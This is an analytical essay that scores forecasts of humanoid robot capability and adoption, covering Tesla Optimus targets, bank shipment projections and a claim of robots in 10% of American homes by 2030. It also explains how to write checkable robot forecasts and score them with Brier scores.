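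Professional forecasters also disagree about robots in warehouses. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page on the future of manual jobs, Nathan Metzger thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell "competent general-purpose warehouse workers before 2030". Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy. Both could be right, since a company can sell a competent robot that few warehouses can afford. Yann Riviere notes that replacing 7 million workers would take a great many robots, however capable.

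### Optimus and other executive targets

Musk's latest date for delivering Optimus to outside customers is late 2027, but Tesla still has problems to solve first. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that these include the AI, the hands and durability, since the robot must not wear out after a month of use. Tesla also has no fleet of robots collecting data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks.

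ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Musk aims to build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* quotes a much looser timeline from Musk, "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer". Building 20,000 a week would mean just over a million a year, more than 20 times the whole industry's annualized shipments in the first half of 2026. It would also meet the 2030 target described in Humanoid Guide's *Elon Musk and Optimus*.

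Musk bases his forecast of a billion humanoids in ten years on annual doubling, which he says gives tenfold growth every three to four years, according to Finance.ua's *Маск спрогнозував появу мільярда гуманоїдних роботів за 10 років*. The tenfold figure is right, but annual doubling would fall short of a billion. If the world has about 65,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, ten doublings would give 67 million. Reaching a billion in a decade would require 2.6-fold growth every year.

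Other executives have made bolder forecasts about what robots will be able to do. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia CEO'su* reports Huang's forecast that humanoids would reach human level in 2026. The year is almost over, and the best systems still fail at ordinary chores such as loading a dishwasher. The head of Neura Robotics expects robots to take over every physical task in "the next 2-5 years", according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Nobody can call that forecast wrong until the five years have passed.

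### Bank forecasts of shipments

Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 robot shipments in 2026 can soon be scored. The three research firms that counted shipments in the first half of the year found 19,100 to 25,000. Manufacturers would therefore have to ship 65,000 to 71,000 in the second half, around three times as many, to reach 90,000. The Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000, which would leave fewer than 50,000 to ship, so the forecast could still come true by that count. Since the result may depend on whose count is used, scoring the forecast requires a named source as well as a date.

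The bank's numbers for 2026 and 2030 imply growth of 91% a year, not the 86% that Fortune (2026) reports. The bank also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to below $17,000 in 2030. That is a fall of about 13% a year, which seems much easier to achieve.

JPMorgan forecasts that US humanoid robot production could reach 400,000 units by 2030 (Gunn, 2026). IDC's figures imply that non-Chinese manufacturers accounted for only about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Even if American companies made all of them, US production would have to more than triple each year for four years to meet the forecast.

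### One American household in ten

Brooks cites the head of an unnamed humanoid company who said that humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so that would be about 13 million.

A generous starting point is 10,000 homes at the end of 2026. That is the number of robots 1X hopes to build in its factory's first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, and few if any customers have received one. If the deadline is the end of 2030, the number of homes must grow by a factor g each year, where

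10,000 × g⁴ = 13,000,000, so g = 1,300^(1/4) ≈ 6.

The number of homes with a humanoid would have to grow sixfold every year. It would have to grow almost 11-fold a year if only 1,000 homes have one at the end of 2026, or if 10,000 homes have one now but "by 2030" means the start of that year.

Brooks goes too far when he says no technology has ever come close to scaling at that rate. The number of American households with a television grew from about 8,000 in 1946 to almost 3.9 million, or 9% of households, in 1950, which is nearly fivefold growth each year. But televisions worked well on the day they arrived, and buyers didn't have to worry about one falling on a child. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, 10,000 homes would become about 36,000 by the end of 2030.

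Worldwide humanoid shipments grew about fourfold to fivefold in the year to mid-2026, so sixfold growth in a single year is conceivable, but sustaining it for four years would be much harder. If shipments grew at a constant annual rate between Bank of America's forecasts of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, they would total about 2.4 million over those five years. Even if all of those robots went to American homes, they would reach less than 2% of households.

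Other manufacturers also expect later dates. Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics expected widespread factory use between 2028 and 2030 and affordable home robots about five years after that, according to DonanımHaber. A manager at Humanoid told Sifted that the company would probably start moving towards household uses from 2030. The 10% claim is therefore extremely unlikely to come true, even if home robots improve quickly.

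### Rintamaki's forecast for the end of 2026

Jacob Rintamaki wrote that by the end of 2026 robotic manipulation "could be human speed" with at least "one nine", or 90%, of "general-purpose reliability in the real world". He called the claim very provocative and conceded that the evaluations available to measure it were primitive.

He argued that companies could improve robots in many ways at once, with simulation, internet video, recordings of people at work, teleoperation and more computing at run time. 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought some inputs like these could grow more than a hundredfold within the year. He was right, because at the pace reported in September, Figure's Index dataset adds 90,000 hours, a hundred times the video 1X used, in about two days.

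Whether he was right about the robots depends first on the meaning of "general-purpose".

| Task set | Best evidence | Success rate | Speed | 90% at human speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job in a prepared workplace | Sanctuary AI's wire-plugging arm | Above 99.5% | 2.54 seconds per wire | Yes |
| A few chosen tasks, with training for each | GEN-1 | 99% | 12 seconds to fold a box | Probably, for some tasks |
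| Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes | Helix 2.5 | 56% | Up to 3 minutes allowed per towel | No |
| Short new tasks after one demonstration | GEN-1.5 | 59% | Not reported | No |
| Varied tasks in simulation | Best agent-based system on RoboDojo | 84.4% | Computing time not counted | No |

On the most favourable reading, robots only need to manage a range of tasks that engineers have trained them to do. Activant Capital reports that Generalist's GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row and serviced robot vacuums more than 200 times in a row. If Generalist didn't select those runs from a larger set, the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the success rates have lower limits of about 96% and 98%, well above one nine (90%). But few people would call a robot general-purpose if it needs an hour of new data for each task.

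Wang Xingxing, the head of Unitree, has a definition closer to the everyday meaning. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Jungco, 2026) reports that his milestone is about 80% success in unfamiliar places by robots following simple spoken or written commands. Helix 2.5 also fell well short of that milestone, and it had a separately fine-tuned policy for each chore.

The 90% threshold also needs to be defined as either an average across tasks or a minimum for each task. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time on nine tasks and 9% of the time on a tenth averages exactly 90%, so it would pass the first test and fail the second. A robot that succeeds 89% of the time on all ten would fail both, but it might be far more useful around the house than the first robot.

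"Human speed" could mean the pace of a person working by hand, the pace of a person teleoperating the same robot, or the pace the job requires. Xiaomi's nut-fitting humanoid met the job's required pace by keeping up with a car production line. For most tasks, matching a teleoperator is easier than matching a person working by hand, but in May even the best policy on PhAIL was far slower than a teleoperator.

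Rintamaki was wrong if his words are taken in their ordinary sense. A new system could still appear before the end of December, but it would have to be much faster and more reliable in unfamiliar places than any published so far. He would be right if "general-purpose" meant that one underlying model could learn many tasks well with separate training. He also wrote "could be" without giving a probability, so it is impossible to say how wrong he was.

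A 90% success rate would not satisfy many industrial customers. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* sets a target of 99.9% at human speed or faster, which means one failure in 1,000 attempts instead of one in 10.

### Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts

Robot forecasts have mostly been too optimistic, except those about running. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts for AI in general with the 18 months of progress since early 2025 and found them mostly too pessimistic. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

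Some of the misses were large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

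The questions behind this finding cover mathematics, coding, the time horizon of AI agents, AI use at work and company revenue, but not robots' ability to handle objects.

Forecasters also did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI found that most median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The underestimation that Todd describes may therefore come partly from the length of the forecasts, because a small error in the assumed rate of progress grows over time.

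Part of Todd's lesson carries over to robots. General-purpose language models can now control robot arms, so anyone who underestimates those models will also underestimate what the arms can do. The sudden jump in RoboDojo scores in autumn 2026 is a clear example. Todd also admits that he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial, when on a steady exponential trend it represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Robot forecasters could easily make the same mistake.

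But the lesson doesn't apply to forecasts of how many robots people will buy, which depend on factories, prices, safety and working robot hands as well as software. Todd himself notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People adopted AI more slowly than its abilities improved, even though software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Brooks argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, citing the operating system Unix. Its development began in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, but Microsoft's systems were still far more common then.

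Forecasters should also trust robot executives less than Todd's results suggest they should trust the heads of AI companies. By Brooks's count, none of the 18 driverless-car predictions whose deadlines had passed came true. Huang's forecast for 2026 has also failed. Forecasters should raise their estimates of what new software can do with existing robots, but keep discounting executives' dates for mass production and household use.

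### How to write and score a robot forecast

A forecast that two people can score in the same way has to fix five things in advance: the task, the place, the reliability, the speed and the amount of human help. Epoch AI used a similar set of criteria for its fourteen tasks, though with cost in place of human help. For example:

*By 31 December 2028, a robot will attempt Figure's three chores in 30 homes where nobody has collected training data. It will succeed in at least 90% of 420 attempts, in no more than twice the time an average adult takes, without any human help. An outside organisation will do the scoring.*

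To raise its success rate from 56% to 90%, Helix 2.5 would have to make mistakes about 5.5 times less often, if mistakes occur at a constant rate. That would take until about October 2030 at the pace of Tesla's driver-assistance software, or until about February 2028 at the pace of METR's longer trend for software tasks. A forecaster who uses these two trends as a reference class and finds them equally plausible would start with a probability near 50%.

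The record of predictions about self-driving cars is a better starting point for judging an executive's deadline. Brooks scored 18 of these predictions, and none succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession adds one success and one failure to the record, so that a short run of failures doesn't produce a probability of zero, and gives a 1/20, or 5%, chance of success. This is probably too low for an easier target, such as Tesla's first delivery to an outside customer, because the 18 predictions all concerned one technology and Brooks scored them strictly.

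The forecaster then adjusts for evidence that the reference class leaves out. For the household question, better language models and much larger datasets raise the estimate. The speed limit lowers it, because Helix 2.5 had up to three minutes for each towel. The need for an outside scorer also lowers it, because an organisation has to be willing to pay for the test. The forecaster might settle on 40%.

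The Brier score measures how far a probability p was from the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if a robot passes the test by the end of 2028, and 0.4² = 0.16 if none does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

If the true probability of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe rather than exaggerating it.

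The score on a single forecast gives almost no information about skill, because a good forecaster will often be on the wrong side of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Expertise in robotics may therefore be a poor substitute for a good forecasting record.

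Forecasting questions about robots also tend to resolve together. A single new model could lead to questions about laundry, kitchens and warehouse picking all being resolved in the same month, so 38 such questions would provide less evidence of forecasting skill than 38 independent ones. A fair test of robot forecasters would include questions about manipulation, walking, prices and sales, spread over several years.
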